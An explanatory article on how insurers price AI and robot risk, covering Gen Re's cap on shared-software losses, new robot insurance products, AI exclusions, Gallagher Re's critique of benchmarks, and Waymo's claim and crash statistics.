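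In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re proposed that insurers use contract limits to protect themselves against AI and cyber losses that have no record from which to estimate a probability. In its example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, that bring in $150 million a year. The insurer can estimate from experience that ordinary incidents will cost about $50 million. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. If someone corrupted the assistant and all 4,000 claimed the full limit, the insurer would owe $8 billion. A special limit of $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software source would reduce this to $400 million, whatever the probability of the event.

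The same clause could cap the losses from one faulty robot update, but the insurer would still need to estimate the probability of such an event to set a price. If the $400 million event has a 1% chance each year, its expected annual cost is $4 million. At 5%, it is $20 million. The cap limits how much the insurer can lose if its estimate is wrong. Losses above the cap fall on the robot's operator, or on an injured person if the operator can't pay.

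### Cover that robot owners can buy

Insurers are selling robot policies despite these gaps. In October 2026 Tokio Marine, a large Japanese insurer, announced cover for wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, to go on sale in November. PYMNTS reports that it covers repairs, third-party claims, and the cost of substitute workers or rented robots. Premiums will depend on each robot's use and surroundings, and will be about 20% higher than for conventional industrial equipment. That 20% combines several kinds of loss with whatever the insurer adds for uncertainty, so it doesn't measure how much more dangerous the robots are. The policy excludes losses from cyberattacks, according to Segye Ilbo's *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*, so the insurer won't have to pay if an attack makes a whole fleet fail together.

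China Pacific sells insurance for humanoid robots by the day, week or month to match rental periods. Another Chinese insurer, PICC, covers robots on the rental platform Sharebot without requiring a fixed address. By April 2026, the platform had more than 1,000 insured robots with total cover of over 200 million yuan. That is roughly 200,000 yuan ($28,000) per robot, which is small compared with the cost of a serious injury.

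*Zurich, YAS launch embedded robotics insurance in Hong Kong* (Lisay, 2026) describes how Zurich and the insurance firm YAS design cover for particular settings in Hong Kong. A robot among shoppers presents different risks from one beside heavy machinery. The policies pay for repairs and for the deductibles on related policies. These losses are easier to price than injuries because the price of the robot limits the repair bill.

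Demand for robot insurance comes partly from customers. *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* (An, 2025) quotes a robot maker whose overseas buyers insist on insurance before using its machines. It also mentions a robot that broke its leg while dancing and another that walked into someone.

Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026) reports that Mitsui Sumitomo, which insures users of a wheeled humanoid from the start-up Zeals, bought shares in a developer of robot AI to see more closely how such systems behave and fail. Zeals plans to build 100 of its robots and run them for a total of 10,000 hours. If a robot works 2,000 hours a year and leads to 0.01 claims a year, those 10,000 hours will produce 0.05 claims on average, so the insurer will probably learn nothing about claims from them.

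Other insurers are excluding AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for these exclusions, and that over 60 insurers filed for them in 2026. The debate behind the exclusions is mostly about generative AI in offices. Madhok expects traditional policies to still cover most robot accidents, but a company whose robots run on a VLA would benefit from checking how its policy defines AI.

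### Test results in place of claims

In June 2026 Gallagher Re argued that current evaluations of AI models are unfit for underwriting. According to Global Reinsurance, the broker objects that benchmarks measure what a model can do on fixed tasks, while insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' models will fail together. Developers also tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the scores. Gallagher Re also warned that insurers without independent access to a model may end up charging for uncertainty instead of actual risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

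The criticism is about AI models in general, but it also applies to a robot benchmark that records only whether the cup reached the shelf. Tests that record dangerous behaviour in the real operating conditions could address much of this criticism.

Trout and colleagues think that such tests can substitute for missing claims data. They distinguish benchmarks from performance evaluations, which test a particular system in a simulation of its actual use. These evaluations cover the current version, while past claims may involve software that customers no longer run. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the risk being insurable, but the point about old software is sound.

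Even a good test measures failures rather than claims, so an insurer would still need real values for the invented shares in the earlier table. Tests are therefore more useful for setting relative prices than absolute ones. If two controllers do the same work in the same warehouse and one behaves dangerously a tenth as often, an insurer can justify a discount for it without knowing either claim rate exactly. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for strong security.

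### What robotaxis have that other robots lack

Robotaxi insurers have mileage, crash reports and a large record of human driving for comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline of more than 500,000 claims from human drivers. The first two rows below show the counts from Human Progress. Waymo (2024) reported 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims even when the comparison was with cars from 2018 to 2021 that had modern safety technology.

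The other rows come from Waymo's crash data up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts are calculated from the crash reductions it published. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human baseline.

| Event | Miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
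|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claims | 25.3 million | 2 | 26 | 92% (72–99%) |
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | 9 | 78 | 88% (78–95%) |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | 271 million | about 3 | about 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Crashes with any injury | 271 million | about 185 | about 1,030 | 82% (79–84%) |

If Waymo's cars had the human claim rate, the chance of two or fewer injury claims would be about 1 in 500 million. Their rate is therefore clearly lower, but an insurer still couldn't use it to price the risk precisely. Two claims are compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 over the same distance, a thirtyfold range, and both claims were still open, so their cost was unknown. At the study's rate of 11 claims in 25.3 million miles, reaching 1,082 claims would take about 2.5 billion miles, nine times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

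Waymo took part in the claims study and produced the crash analysis itself. Its cars also did better than human drivers in independent work, though by a smaller margin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than them in Austin. The Austin result is much less certain than the total because Waymo drove only a small part of its miles there.

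The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers also depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with a reported injury but 55% lower for those reported to the police. Quartz (2026) objects that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare to compare well, because at the national rate used earlier, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three over Waymo's whole distance.

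*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) shows how much uncertainty remains for an insurer. It applies Bühlmann's method to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix's own record got a weight of 0.46 in its estimate, and Austin's got 0.12. By these weights, a city would need about 56 million miles before its own record counted for half of its estimate. The study assumes 7.3 million miles in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, which is probably too low, since Waymo's figures imply about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone.

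Estimates for cities with no record are much less precise. The 95% interval for Miami is 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The central estimate of 0.68 is far below the rates of 2.9 to 10.2 in the existing cities, probably because the model attributes a sixfold increase in crashes to the software version behind nearly all the reports, and the forecast seems to omit that increase. Jang warns that these are reportable crashes, which are roughly ten times as common as liability claims, and that every software release changes the risk.

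Insurers already sell cover for self-driving vehicles. Allianz will insure Waymo's fleets in London and Munich, and Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla drivers about half as much per mile when the car's supervised self-driving system is on. Lemonade can do this because the car reports which miles the software drove, and because it knows how much human drivers cost to insure. An insurer of kitchen robots could get the operating hours from the robot's logs, but it would still lack a human baseline, since people rarely file claims for dishes they break at home.
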